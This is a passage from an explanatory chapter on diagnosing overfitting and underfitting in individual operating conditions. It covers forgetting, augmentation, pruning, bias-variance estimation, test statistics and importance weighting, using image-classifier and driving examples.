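### Test images that a network forgets

Stern, Corn and Weinshall (2025), in *Forget Me Not*, looked for overfitting that the average hides. They recorded which test images a network classified correctly after each epoch, which is one pass through the training data. Their forget fraction $F_e$ is the share of test images that the network gets right after epoch $e$ and wrong at the end of training. The reverse share, $L_e$, covers images that it gets wrong after epoch $e$ and right at the end. The two are related to accuracy by

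$$\text{final accuracy} = \text{accuracy after epoch } e + L_e - F_e$$

Suppose accuracy rises from 70% after epoch 50 to 80% at the end of training. The network might have learned 10% of the images and forgotten none, or learned 16% and forgotten 6%. Neither case is overfitting by the usual definition, because accuracy rose. Stern and colleagues call the second case local overfitting.

They trained four families of image networks (ResNet, ConvNeXt, ViT and MaxViT) on the standard datasets CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and ImageNet, and found some forgetting in every setting. On ImageNet, the small, base and large versions of ConvNeXt had similar accuracies of 83.2%, 83.3% and 82.9%, but the forget fraction rose with size. *Relearning Forgotten Knowledge* (Stern and Weinshall, 2024), an earlier version of the work, varied the amount of data and found much more forgetting when a ResNet-18 was trained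 on only 10% of CIFAR-100. Both results match the classical picture.

Double descent can also happen during training. When many training labels are wrong, test accuracy often rises, dips while the network memorises the wrong labels, and then rises again. Stern and colleagues found that most of the images the network began to classify correctly in the second rise were not the ones it had lost in the dip. Average accuracy can therefore recover while the network still misclassifies particular images that it got right before the dip.

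Their remedy uses copies of the network saved earlier in training. They take the copy with the highest forget fraction, blend its predictions with those of the final network, and repeat the search with the blend as the new starting point. They can also train one ordinary network to imitate the blend. On CIFAR-100 this raised accuracy from 78.9% to 80.3%, and on TinyImageNet from 65.3% to 70.0%. On ImageNet, blending did not improve accuracy for the small ConvNeXt, but added 0.3 points for the base version and 1.0 for the large one, which fits the finding that larger networks forget more.

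A positive forget fraction is weak evidence by itself. Predictions near the boundary between two classes flip during training, and $F_e$ counts every flip that happens to end on the wrong side. Stern and colleagues reply that many of the examples misclassified at the end had been classified correctly for much of the training. Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018) found in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning* that different architectures tend to forget the same training images, so the forgetting of training images isn't purely random.

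It is less clear that forgotten images come from rare conditions. Stern and colleagues also analyse a simplified linear network. Other things being equal, this network forgets a point sooner if the point lies mostly along the directions in which the data vary most. Points from a rare condition would be more likely to lie along the other directions.

### Augmentation that helps the average and harms some classes

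Engineers often regularise image networks with data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of each image, such as random crops. Allowing smaller crops makes the augmentation stronger. In *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2022), Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun varied the minimum crop size for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, averaging over 20 networks per setting. Lowering the minimum from 100% of the image to 8% raised average accuracy, but accuracy on "barn spider" fell from 68% to 46% and on "academic gown" from 62% to 40%.

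The best single limit gave an average accuracy of 77.29%. Using the best limit for each class would have raised it to 79.37%, so a single limit forces the same kind of compromise in a neural network as in the drone example. The two-point gap is probably an overestimate, because it relies on the best of several measured results for each class, and some of those results are high by luck.

Balestriero and colleagues explain the losses by how much of an object a crop leaves visible. Networks could still recognise some classes from 8% of the image, but others became harder to recognise once the crop kept less than about half. Training on a crop that no longer shows the labelled object teaches the network a wrong answer. Balestriero and colleagues prove that a network flexible enough to fit such examples perfectly becomes biased. This bias comes from the augmented data, so more flexibility can't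 correct it.

They also found uneven effects from weight decay and dropout, which don't alter the images. The effect of cropping depended on the architecture. In a statistical test at 95% confidence, 4.5% of classes failed to benefit from cropping with ResNet-50, compared with 1.0% for a small ViT and 0.1% for a small ConvNeXt.

Later work found that much of the reported harm came from the test labels. ImageNet gives each image one label, even when the image shows several objects or two classes mean nearly the same thing, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses". In *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment with labels that allow several correct answers. With these labels, the 50 most affected classes lost 1 point of accuracy instead of 5, and the number of classes losing more than 4 points fell from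 83 to 37. Accuracy on "barn spider" was now highest with the strongest augmentation.

The remaining losses came mostly from confusion between related classes. A tight crop of a car may show only a wheel, so the network learns to answer "car" when it sees a wheel. This explains why an obvious remedy had failed. Balestriero and colleagues had stopped cropping the classes that cropping harmed, but those classes didn't recover. Kirichenko and colleagues instead used milder crops for the classes that the network had started to predict too often, such as "car" in this example. They compared the approaches using the original labels:

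| Cropping during training | Accuracy on all classes | 50 most affected classes | Other 950 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong for every class | 76.8% | 53.9% | 78.0% |
| Mild for every class | 74.7% | 59.1% | 75.5% |
| None for the harmed classes | 76.1% | 43.0% | 77.9% |
| Milder for 50 classes predicted too often | 76.7% | 56.3% | 77.8% |

Choosing a setting separately for each class can backfire when the classes share a network. Accuracy on the 50 most affected classes was 11 points lower with no crops for the harmed classes than with strong crops for all classes. A carmaker that turned off augmentation only for its night images couldn't assume that the detector would perform at night like one trained only on night images.

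### Pruning and rare cases

Pruning removes weights from a network to make it smaller and faster, and usually lowers average accuracy only slightly. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, trained 30 networks at each level of pruning to find out which classes lose accuracy. On ImageNet, removing half the weights lowered accuracy from 76.7% to 75.9%, and removing 90% lowered it to 72.6%. Accuracy changed by significantly more or less than the average in 170 classes at 50% pruning and in 637 at 90%. About 50 of the 1,000 classes would pass this test by chance, so chance could account for a sizable part of the count at 50%, but it can't explain the count at 90%. The classes that lost accuracy lost far more, on average, than the others gained.

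Storing the weights with less precision did less damage than removing them. The most aggressive version tested, with 8-bit numbers throughout, significantly shifted 119 classes.

More recent work links the damage to rarity. Khalid, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability*, pruned two kinds of network trained on medical images. In their chest X-ray data, the most common label had 507 times as many training images as the rarest, which had 88. With all four pruning methods they tried, the rarer diseases generally lost accuracy earlier and lost more of it, though there were exceptions. The damage was mildest with SNIP, which keeps the weights that most affect the training loss. But SNIP removes weights before the network trains on the medical images, whereas two of the other methods removed them afterwards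 with no further training, so part of SNIP's advantage may come from this difference in timing.

These losses conflict with the simplest form of the argument about flexibility. When the power curve was equally intricate in both conditions, the drone maker's rare condition needed a more rigid model than the common one. Pruning makes a network more rigid, yet the losses from it are largest for rare diseases.

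However, pruning a network differs from choosing the best network size for a rare disease. Khalid and colleagues suggest that a network learns several overlapping ways to recognise a common disease but only a few for a rare one. Pruning applies one criterion to the whole network, so it is more likely to remove something needed to recognise the rare disease. A small network built for that disease might still do well. The experiments show that spare capacity in a shared network can help with rare cases, so having little data on one condition is not enough reason to shrink the network.

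### When memorising an example helps

If rare cases depend on spare capacity, one reason may be that the network memorises them. In the classical view, memorising single training examples is a sign of overfitting, but Hooker and colleagues cite Feldman and Zhang (2020) as evidence that memorisation can improve predictions on new data.

Memorising a training example can help when a rare kind of case appears only once or twice in training. Suppose one night image shows a person pushing a wheelbarrow. A detector that fits only the more common images might recognise just 30% of such people in future. If it memorises the image and gives the same answer for similar ones, it will be right whenever the label was right, perhaps 95% of the time. Its answer then depends on a single image, so its variance is high, but its error is much lower.

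Memorising does harm when the answer is uncertain. Suppose 30% of the nearly black images from the carmaker's camera show a person. Always answering "no person" is then right 70% of the time. A detector that memorises the label of one such image answers "person" with probability 0.3 and "no person" with probability 0.7, so it is right 0.3² + 0.7² = 58% of the time. Whether memorisation counts as overfitting therefore depends on the noise in that condition as well as the number of examples.

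The experiments on forgetting fit this account. Stern and colleagues saw accuracy fall while networks memorised wrong labels. Accuracy rose again later in training, when most of the examples the networks were still learning had correct labels.

The two kinds of memorisation can be hard to tell apart in practice. Hooker and colleagues identified the images on which pruned and unpruned networks usually gave different answers, and asked 85 people to examine a sample of them alongside other images. The label was wrong or inadequate for 20% of the images that pruning affected, compared with 9% of the others. The networks may therefore have used some of the capacity that pruning removes to memorise mistakes. Hooker and colleagues suggest that cleaning the data might be a better solution than using a larger network.

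### What ensembles can correct

Another way to deal with unstable predictions is to average them across several independently trained networks. In Stern and colleagues' experiments, such an ensemble raised accuracy from 78.9% to 82.1% on CIFAR-100 and from 65.3% to 71.9% on TinyImageNet. Averaging mainly reduces variance, so it should help most in conditions where variance causes most of the error.

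But the networks in an ensemble usually learn from the same training set. They differ in their random starting weights and in the order of the training examples. Averaging removes errors that come from these differences, but not errors that come from the particular 100 night images the carmaker happened to collect. Much of the variance in a thinly covered condition may therefore remain.

Stern and colleagues showed how large a shared error can be by changing 40% of the CIFAR-100 training labels according to a fixed rule. A single network reached 50.0% accuracy, an ensemble of independent networks 55.2%, and a blend of copies saved during one training run 63.4%. The independent networks had all memorised the same wrong labels, so averaging them couldn't remove the shared error, but the earlier copies in the blend were saved before much of that memorisation.

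Balestriero and colleagues expect a similar limit for cropping. They found that the crop size below which a class became unrecognisable was largely the same across six architectures, and they infer that an ensemble would not reduce the uneven effects between classes. They did not test an ensemble directly.

Stern and colleagues also compared the gains from blending on ordinary images and on images altered by removing colour, cropping, or reducing resolution to one of two levels. These alterations resemble changes in operating conditions more closely than classes do. Blending raised accuracy by 0.5 to 1.4 points on the ordinary images and changed it by −0.2 to +1.0 points on the altered ones. Ordinary images gained more in all four comparisons, but the differences were about the size of the standard errors, too small to establish that blending favours one kind of image.

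### From classes to operating conditions

Most of these experiments compare classes or individual images, not operating conditions. A class is one of the network's possible outputs, while a condition is a set of circumstances in which the network has to produce an output. Classes compete because the network can't choose "wheel" when it chooses "car". Day and night share the network's weights but don't compete in this way, so the harm that cropping does by blurring the line between two classes may not occur between conditions.

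A rare class also combines scarce data with label imbalance, which makes a network tend to predict the more common classes when its uncertainty is high. The carmaker's night images are scarce, but their labels are balanced.

Forgotten images also differ from a condition in that researchers identify them from the network's mistakes. Engineers can tell in advance that a drive will take place at night, but they can't use the forget fraction to decide when the car may drive. Finding that forgetting was concentrated at night would be direct evidence for the argument. If forgotten images were scattered evenly over day and night, the network could be overfitting locally without performing worse in one condition than in another.

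Tests with degraded images come closer to real conditions. Hooker and colleagues applied artificial noise, blur, fog and other corruptions to the ImageNet test images. With 90% of the weights removed, accuracy fell by 40% relative to the unpruned network under shot noise, the graininess typical of pictures taken in low light, but by only 8% under a change in brightness. The accuracy lost by making the network more rigid thus varied greatly with the type of corruption. However, these tests altered only the test images, so they do not show how a network's fit depends on the amount of training data from each condition. In the sample that people examined, blurred, low-contrast or otherwise corrupted images were also no more common among those that pruning affected (13.7%) than among the others (14.4%).

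*Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues, 2020) offers another comparison in which the group is separate from the answer. It compares errors for men and women in networks trained to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Blond men made up 0.85% of the training images and blond women 14%. Pruning the networks by removing 95% of their weights lowered overall accuracy only from 94.7% to 93.4%. However, the rate at which they wrongly labelled men as blond rose by about half, while the same rate for women rose by 6%. Hooker and colleagues conclude that pruning preserves average accuracy by sacrificing accuracy on rare attributes.

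Their other figures complicate this conclusion. The men wrongly called blond are not the rare group, since most men in the data have other hair colours. Pruning raised the share of blond men that the networks missed from 63% to about 68%, and the share of blond women, who are far more common in the data, from 19% to about 27%. Total error increased by about a quarter for both men and women. Pruning changed the errors of the two groups differently, but the rarest group didn't have the largest increase in missed cases, perhaps because the unpruned networks already missed most blond men.

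*Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023) reports that engineers can remove up to 90% of a network's weights without adding to such disparities if they use joint training, prune across the whole network at once and do extra fine-tuning.

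## How to measure underfitting and overfitting in each condition

A detector that makes more errors at night than by day may be too rigid for night scenes or too flexible for the few night images it learned from. Some night images may also lack the information needed for a correct detection. To narrow down the cause, engineers can choose the conditions to examine, compare the errors on training data and unseen data within each one, and then retrain the model on resampled data to see how much its predictions change.

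### Choosing the conditions

Engineers usually start with recorded metadata, such as the time and place of each drive. *BehaviorBox* (2025) points out that this works only if someone recorded the right categories. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that failures in medical imaging don't always match the available metadata. A scratched lens could affect the carmaker's detector as much as darkness does, but it wouldn't be recorded in any drive log.

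A condition can also be defined too broadly. Suppose the carmaker collects another 100 night images for testing, and the detector gets 90 right. If 80 of the 100 images show lit streets and 20 show unlit roads, it might get 76 of the lit ones right (95%) but only 14 of the unlit ones (70%). The 90% figure for night then hides the detector's lower accuracy on unlit roads, just as the overall average hid its lower accuracy at night.

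Doctors call this problem hidden stratification. A label such as "lung cancer" covers tumours that look quite different, and a model may recognise some kinds much better than others. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) found performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets. It used three methods to find these subsets: labelling them in full, having someone look for patterns in the errors, and grouping the images automatically.

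Experts can replace categories with a physical quantity, such as the light level for the detector or the range of wind speeds during a flight for the drone. The engineers can then plot error against that quantity without deciding what light level counts as night. *GH-ESD* (2025) argues for this kind of analysis because sharp boundaries between groups are sensitive to chance fluctuations in the error rate. It looks for properties where error rises consistently as the property gets stronger.

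Splitting test data into finer conditions soon leaves some conditions with very few examples. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) describes a test set of 5,000 diabetes patients. Of its 2,689 women, 620 are over 80, and only 6 of those are Hispanic. Of the 32 subgroups formed by gender, age and ethnicity, 8 have fewer than 10 patients. Evaluators often leave such subgroups out or merge them into "other", which can once again hide a subgroup on which the model performs poorly.

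### Searching for groups with high error

If nobody knows which conditions matter, software can search for them. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, describe a method with three steps:

1. A separate network turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar images. The network learned from images paired with text, so it can also place phrases among the images.
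2. A clustering algorithm groups the images by their embeddings, their true labels and the tested model's predictions. Images in one cluster therefore look alike and tend to produce the same mistake.
3. The method uses the text embeddings to describe each cluster in words.

For the carmaker, a cluster described as "a dark country road" might contain images labelled "person" that the detector marks as empty. An engineer could then check whether unlit roads should be a separate condition.

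Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino in 1,235 cases where they already knew which group the model failed on. The data included photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Domino found the group in 36% of cases, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. Because it missed the group in almost two-thirds of cases, finding no such group is weak evidence that none exists.

A group it does find may not be short of data. In some of the test cases the group was rare, but in others its labels were unreliable or the model used a misleading clue. For example, models that detect collapsed lungs sometimes rely on the chest drain used to treat them, and so miss collapsed lungs in patients without a drain, for whom a missed diagnosis could be life-threatening. Adding X-rays with the same link between drains and collapsed lungs would not correct this.

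Some methods cluster images by the tested network's internal representation of them. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that this representation may leave out the differences that explain the errors, because training encourages a network to ignore nuisance variables, such as small differences in how hospitals take their images.

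### Training error and the generalisation gap

After defining the conditions, the engineers measure the error on training data and on unseen data for each condition. The difference between the two errors is that condition's generalisation gap.

| Training error | Gap | What it suggests | What else to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Small | The model fits this condition well | Whether test and training images come from the same drives |
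| Low | Large | High variance, often from overfitting | Whether the unseen images differ in kind from the training images |
| High | Small | Underfitting or noise | Whether the labels are wrong in both sets |
| High | Large | High variance together with bias or noise | Whether the condition mixes several different ones |

Whether a training error is high depends on how much of it is noise. The night error may be high because night images contain less information, so the daytime error is a poor baseline for judging it.

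For the drone maker's local averages, the gap has an exact meaning. Each training flight is one of the $m$ flights in its own window, so it pulls the average towards its own reading. This makes the training error lower than the noise and squared bias together by $s^2/m$, while the error on new flights is higher than that by $s^2/m$. The gap is therefore $2s^2/m$, or twice the variance. With the earlier numbers, when both conditions had the same curvature, the expected errors are:

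| Condition and half-width | Training error | Error on new flights | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm air, shared width (0.138) | 2.000 | 2.001 | 0.001 |
| Strong wind, shared width (0.138) | 1.928 | 2.073 | 0.145 |
| Strong wind, its own best width (0.302) | 1.975 | 2.041 | 0.066 |

Even at the best width, the gap is far larger in strong wind than in calm air because there are fewer strong-wind flights. So a large gap shows high variance, but it doesn't prove that a more rigid model would do better. To establish overfitting, the drone maker has to change the width and measure the error on new flights again. In strong wind, the wider window lowers that error from 2.073 to 2.041, so the shared width was too flexible for that condition.

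The table is less informative for large neural networks. A network that fits every training image has zero training error in all conditions, so its gap equals its error on unseen data. That error contains bias, variance and noise in unknown proportions.

### Retraining on resampled data

Variance is how much predictions change from one training set to another, so measuring it directly would take many training sets. The carmaker can simulate these with the bootstrap. It draws images at random from its training set, putting each one back before the next draw, until it has a new set of the original size. Some images appear several times and others not at all. It repeats this to make, say, 20 sets and trains a detector on each.

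All 20 detectors then process the same night test images. If $f_k(x)$ is the prediction of detector $k$ for image $x$, $\bar f(x)$ the average over the $K$ detectors, and $T_c$ the set of test images from condition $c$, the estimated variance is

$$\widehat{\text{Variance}}_c = \frac{1}{|T_c|}\sum_{x \in T_c} \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(f_k(x) - \bar f(x)\big)^2$$

The formula doesn't use labels, so the test images don't need them. To estimate variance by group, Chen and colleagues recommend either bootstrapping or splitting the data into smaller training sets. Splitting avoids repeated images, but each detector is trained on less data, so the measured variance is usually higher.

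If the images come from a few drives, the carmaker should resample whole drives instead of single frames. Resampling can't produce scenes that nobody photographed, such as a snowy night if none of the 100 night images shows snow.

### Why one training set is not enough

Retraining a large network 20 times on resampled data takes a lot of computation, and many published datasets come with one fixed training set, so researchers often keep that set and change only the random starting weights. Adlam, Gupta and colleagues (2022) prove in *Understanding the bias-variance tradeoff of Bregman divergences* that this overestimates bias and underestimates variance, on average by exactly the same amount.

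For squared error, this follows from the same algebra as the original decomposition. Let $\bar f_D$ be the average prediction over many random starts with one training set $D$, $\bar f$ the average over training sets as well, and $f^*$ the best possible prediction. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_D\big[(\bar f_D - f^*)^2\big] = (\bar f - f^*)^2 + \mathbb{E}_D\big[(\bar f_D - \bar f)^2\big]$$

The left side is the squared bias that researchers measure, on average, from one training set. It equals the true squared bias plus the variance caused by the choice of training set.

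The carmaker's detector had a squared bias of 0.06 and a variance of 0.09 at night. Suppose 0.07 of that variance comes from which images the drivers happened to collect and 0.02 from the random starting weights. If the carmaker retrains only with new starting weights, it will measure a variance of about 0.02 and a squared bias of about 0.13. It might then build a more flexible detector instead of collecting the additional night images it needs.

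Adlam and colleagues prove this for all Bregman divergences, a family of error measures that includes squared error and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities. Each member comes from a convex function $F$:

$$D_F(y \,\|\, x) = F(y) - F(x) - F'(x)(y-x)$$

Setting $F(x) = x^2$ gives $(y-x)^2$. For other members, a "central prediction" takes the place of the average. With the Kullback–Leibler divergence, for instance, researchers average the logarithms of the probabilities and then rescale the result so that the probabilities sum to one. If $c_D$ is the central prediction for one training set and $c$ the central prediction over all of them, then for a fixed answer $y$

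$$\mathbb{E}_D\big[D_F(y \,\|\, c_D)\big] = D_F(y \,\|\, c) + \mathbb{E}_D\big[D_F(c \,\|\, c_D)\big]$$

The last term again moves from variance to bias. It is probably largest in conditions with little training data, where the model depends most on the particular examples in the training set.

### Telling bias from noise

Subtracting the estimated variance from the error leaves squared bias plus noise. For the carmaker's detector at night, this is 0.20 − 0.09 = 0.11. Chen and colleagues warn that squared bias and noise are difficult to separate when the inputs have many dimensions, and that no method can guarantee an accurate estimate of the noise without further assumptions about the data.

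Comparing two models shows how much their squared bias differs, because the noise is the same for both. Suppose a larger detector has a night error of 0.19 and a variance of 0.11. Its squared bias and noise add up to 0.08, so its squared bias is 0.03 lower than the smaller detector's. The noise also can't be above 0.08. If this sum levels off at 0.08 for even larger detectors, most of it could be noise or a bias that all of them share. Data from a thermal camera on the same road would help to tell which.

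This cancellation is exact for squared error. When engineers count mistakes instead, Domingos's formula multiplies the noise by a factor that depends on how often the detectors give the best answer. That factor differs between models, so the noise does not cancel completely.

Engineers should compare both models on the same test cases. In strong wind, the drone maker's two window widths had errors of 2.073 and 2.041 on new flights. Single readings are so noisy that detecting this difference with a separate set of test flights for each width would take an enormous number of flights. Testing both widths on the same flights removes most of that noise from the comparison. If the noise follows a bell curve, the drone maker then needs roughly a fiftieth as many flights per width.

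### Learning curves

A learning curve shows how the error in a condition falls as the number of training examples $n$ grows. Chen and colleagues assume that, once $n$ is large enough, it follows

$$\text{Error}_c(n) = a\,n^{-b} + d$$

The engineers train on random subsets of different sizes, measure the error at each size and fit $a$, $b$ and $d$. The first term is the error that more data would remove. The floor $d$ contains the noise and any bias that would remain with unlimited data.

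The floor is hard to estimate, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the carmaker trains on 25, 50 and 100 night images. These three curves fit almost equally well:

| Floor $d$ | Exponent $b$ | 25 images | 50 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.350 | 0.265 | 0.200 | 0.079 | 0.031 |
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.350 | 0.262 | 0.200 | 0.097 | 0.065 |
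| 0.10 | 0.66 | 0.350 | 0.258 | 0.200 | 0.122 | 0.105 |

They differ by less than 0.01 over the range the carmaker can measure, but by a factor of more than three at 10,000 images. The curve gives a reasonable estimate of the error after adding a few hundred more images, but not of the lowest possible error.

### Income, deaths in intensive care and book reviews

Chen and colleagues applied these methods to three tasks, using groups of people instead of operating conditions. They wanted to know whether differences in error between groups came from too little data, an unsuitable model or missing information. In each task they trained one model for all groups. Early trials with a separate model for each group had raised the error for every group, because each model had less data to learn from.

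In the first task, a model used census data on 32,561 people to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. Two-thirds of them were men, yet the error rate was 8.5 percentage points (±6.9) higher for men than for women. The model missed 44.8% of high-earning women and 38.8% of high-earning men. It also wrongly labelled 3.3% of lower-earning women and 11.1% of lower-earning men as high earners.

The difference between men and women in how often the model missed high earners fell by 40% when the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people. Extrapolating the fitted curves to unlimited data gives a remaining difference of about 4 points. For people wrongly labelled as high earners, the extrapolated difference is about 8 points, the same as the measured one, so more of the same data would not remove it.

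The noise estimates supported the same conclusion but were not very reliable. A nearest-neighbour method put the lowest achievable error at 10–19% for men and 4–7% for women, but another method contradicted this by putting it at no more than 4% for men. Chen and colleagues also looked for groups in which the difference was unusually large. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41% of high-earning women but only 16% of high-earning men. The researchers suggest recording more detailed job categories, since the available ones may explain men's salaries better than women's.

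The second task was to predict deaths in hospital from the clinical notes of 25,879 intensive-care patients in Boston. Scarcity of data alone didn't explain the errors here either. Hispanic patients had the lowest error, although they made up only about 3% of the data and White patients made up 71%. Error was much higher for Black patients than for Hispanic patients, although the two groups had similar death rates.

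More data reduced some of the differences between groups. But for cancer patients, the error ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups, and the learning curves suggested that adding more patients might not help every group. Chen and colleagues instead recommend collecting more information about each patient, such as laboratory results and a fuller medical history.

In the third task, a model predicted star ratings from the text of 13,244 book reviews, 18% of them about books by women. The mean squared error was 0.358 for women's books and 0.224 for men's. The fitted floors were nearly identical, at 0.0013 and 0.0011, so Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to bias and variance. But a floor of 0.0011 means that a model with enough data could use word counts to predict a rating to within about 0.03 stars, which is hard to believe.

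A direct experiment gives better evidence. Chen and colleagues fixed the number of reviews of men's books at 1,939 and gradually added reviews of women's books until the numbers were equal. The error for women's books fell well below the error for men's. They conclude that targeted data collection might remove the difference. But the experiment used a different kind of model from the main analysis, so it doesn't show how much the model in the main analysis would have improved.

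Chen and colleagues conclude from the three tasks that more data is often enough to reduce differences between groups, and that engineers should try this before constraining a model in ways that lower its accuracy. Their results support this where variance is the main cause of the differences. For executives and cancer patients, new information about each person was the more promising remedy.

### Small test samples

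All these comparisons depend on test results, which are imprecise when a condition has few test cases. If a model gets a share $\hat p$ of $n$ independent cases right, the Wilson interval gives an approximate 95% range for its true accuracy:

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

With 90 right out of 100, the range is about 83% to 94%. With 9,000 right out of 10,000, it is about half a percentage point either way. The detector got 14 of the 20 unlit roads right, which gives a range of 48% to 85%. It could be right only about half the time on such roads, or nearly as often as on an average night.

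The formula assumes a random sample of independent cases. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) describes audits by the certification company TÜV Austria, which require a precise statistical definition of where the system will operate and a test on independent samples from that domain.

In *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) simulated drawing samples of chatbot answers in which those that users had rejected were about twice as likely to appear as others. The estimates of user satisfaction were biased, and larger samples didn't correct the bias. The carmaker would have the same problem if its night test images came mainly from drives in which the driver had to take over.

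### Pooling the estimates

When a condition has few test cases, evaluators can improve its accuracy estimate by also using results from other conditions, through the partial pooling described earlier for radon levels. Kawano and colleagues calculate the weights in the same way, from the variance of true accuracy between conditions and the sampling variance of each condition's measured accuracy.

Pooling can hide a condition in which the detector does poorly, which is what the carmaker wants to find. Suppose true accuracy varies between conditions with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points around an average of 95%. The detector got only 70% of the 20 unlit roads right, but that result has a sampling standard deviation of about 10 points, so it gets a weight of only 0.19 and the pooled estimate is about 90%. The carmaker should report the unpooled result as well.

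Extra information reduces this problem. Kawano and colleagues estimated the accuracy of Microsoft's language model phi-4 on 34 types of task, using about 27 graded questions for each. Pooling alone barely improved the estimates. When they also grouped related tasks and used how often earlier models had answered each question correctly, the typical error fell from 8.2 to 5.9 percentage points, about as much as if they had doubled the number of graded questions. The resulting 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 93% to 95% of the time. The carmaker could use the light level as extra information in the same way.

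### Testing many conditions at once

The highest measured error tends to rise as engineers test more conditions, even if the model is equally accurate in all of them. Suppose a model has an error rate of 10% in each of 20 conditions, with 100 test cases in each. The highest measured error will typically be about 16%, and an engineer who looks only at that condition will think something is wrong there.

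The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits false alarms when engineers test many conditions. For each of $m$ conditions, the engineers calculate a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the measured one if the condition had no effect. They sort the conditions by p-value, smallest first, and find the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th p-value is at most $qk/m$. They then report the first $k$ conditions. If the tests are independent, this keeps the expected share of false alarms among the reported conditions at or below $q$, for example 10%.

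A second check is to test error patterns on fresh data. In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) split their test questions in half, looked for error patterns in one half and checked them in the other. They knew that questions requiring a long chain of lookups were harder for the language model they tested, but even this real pattern was larger in the half used to find it. The error rate on these questions was 67 percentage points higher than on the rest in that half and 48 points higher in the other.

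They also tried their own method, which compares observed patterns with randomly shuffled ones. In simulations with no real patterns, it produced more false alarms than Benjamini–Hochberg. On one benchmark, it wrongly confirmed a pattern in 8.5% of simulations, compared with 1.4% for Benjamini–Hochberg.

Such corrections make real differences easier to miss. With 115 to 160 test questions, their method confirmed a true difference of 5 to 15 points in fewer than 10% of simulations. The difference had to be at least 36 points for the method to detect it 80% of the time. So a serious failure may still exist even if an audit of this size reports no failing condition. Engineers can keep the correction small by choosing a short list of conditions before they see any errors.

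### General-purpose models

Outsiders can't apply most of this procedure to the leading general-purpose models, because they have neither the training data nor the means to retrain. They can still measure errors by type of task. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. The questions form 136 families, each made up of an original question and three close variants. Every model answered every question six times.

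The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also estimated how often a model would answer a whole family correctly four times, which takes 16 right answers in a row. The same five models averaged only 86% on this measure.

The results varied by type of task. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon achieved this consistency on 97.5% of the mathematical and algorithmic families but only 69.9% of the vision families. Smaller differences mean little with so few families. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 88.9% on the 18 reasoning and language families, with a 95% interval of 72% to 100%. Across all models, 73% of wrong answers came from errors in visual perception, most often misjudging position or direction or miscounting objects.

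On average, about half of the shortfall in consistency came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and half from questions that it sometimes got right. A model's repeated answers differ because it chooses words partly at random, while the trained network stays the same, so this variation is not variance over training sets. A model could give the same wrong answer six times when a version trained on different data would have been right. The benchmark would count that as a consistent failure, although variance over training sets caused it.

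Models from different companies often failed on the same question. In one family of four questions, 15 of the 18 models had trouble with the same variant, while the other three caused few errors. This suggests a shared weakness more than bad luck in one training set, but the companies' training data probably overlap, so the models are not independent retrainings.

Outsiders can also change a setting and see which conditions it affects. When Kelly and colleagues raised Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high, its consistency rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and algorithmic tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision tasks. More reasoning therefore can't be the main remedy for that model's visual errors.

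These figures don't estimate error rates in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of an earlier set of models had got wrong. The comparison with people is still useful for choosing which conditions to test. Across 19 types of task, those that people found easier tended to be harder for the models (rank correlation −0.64). Counting objects and reading text in images were among the easiest for people and the hardest for the models. Engineers who test only the conditions that people find difficult could therefore miss those where a model fails.

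## Reweighting and resampling the training data

Once the carmaker finds that its detector does badly at night, it could weight each night image more heavily during training. This needs no new data, but it makes the trained model depend more on a few images. In large networks, the extra weight can also lose its effect.

### Importance weights

A learning algorithm normally minimises the average loss over the training examples, where the loss is the measure of error used in training. Reweighting multiplies each example's loss by a factor that depends on its condition. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, describe the standard choice, called the importance weight:

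$$w_c = \frac{p_c}{r_c}$$

Here $r_c$ is the condition's share of the training data, and $p_c$ is its share of the mix that the engineers are aiming for, such as its exposure on the road. The expected weighted loss is then

$$\sum_c r_c\,w_c\,\text{Loss}_c = \sum_c p_c\,\text{Loss}_c$$

which is the average loss in the target mix.

Night images make up 0.99% of the carmaker's training data. Matching a 20% exposure to night conditions requires a weight of 20.2 for each night image and 0.81 for each day image. Giving day and night equal influence requires weights of 50.5 and 0.505, so one night image counts as much as 100 day images. Reweighting cannot help with a condition that has no training images.

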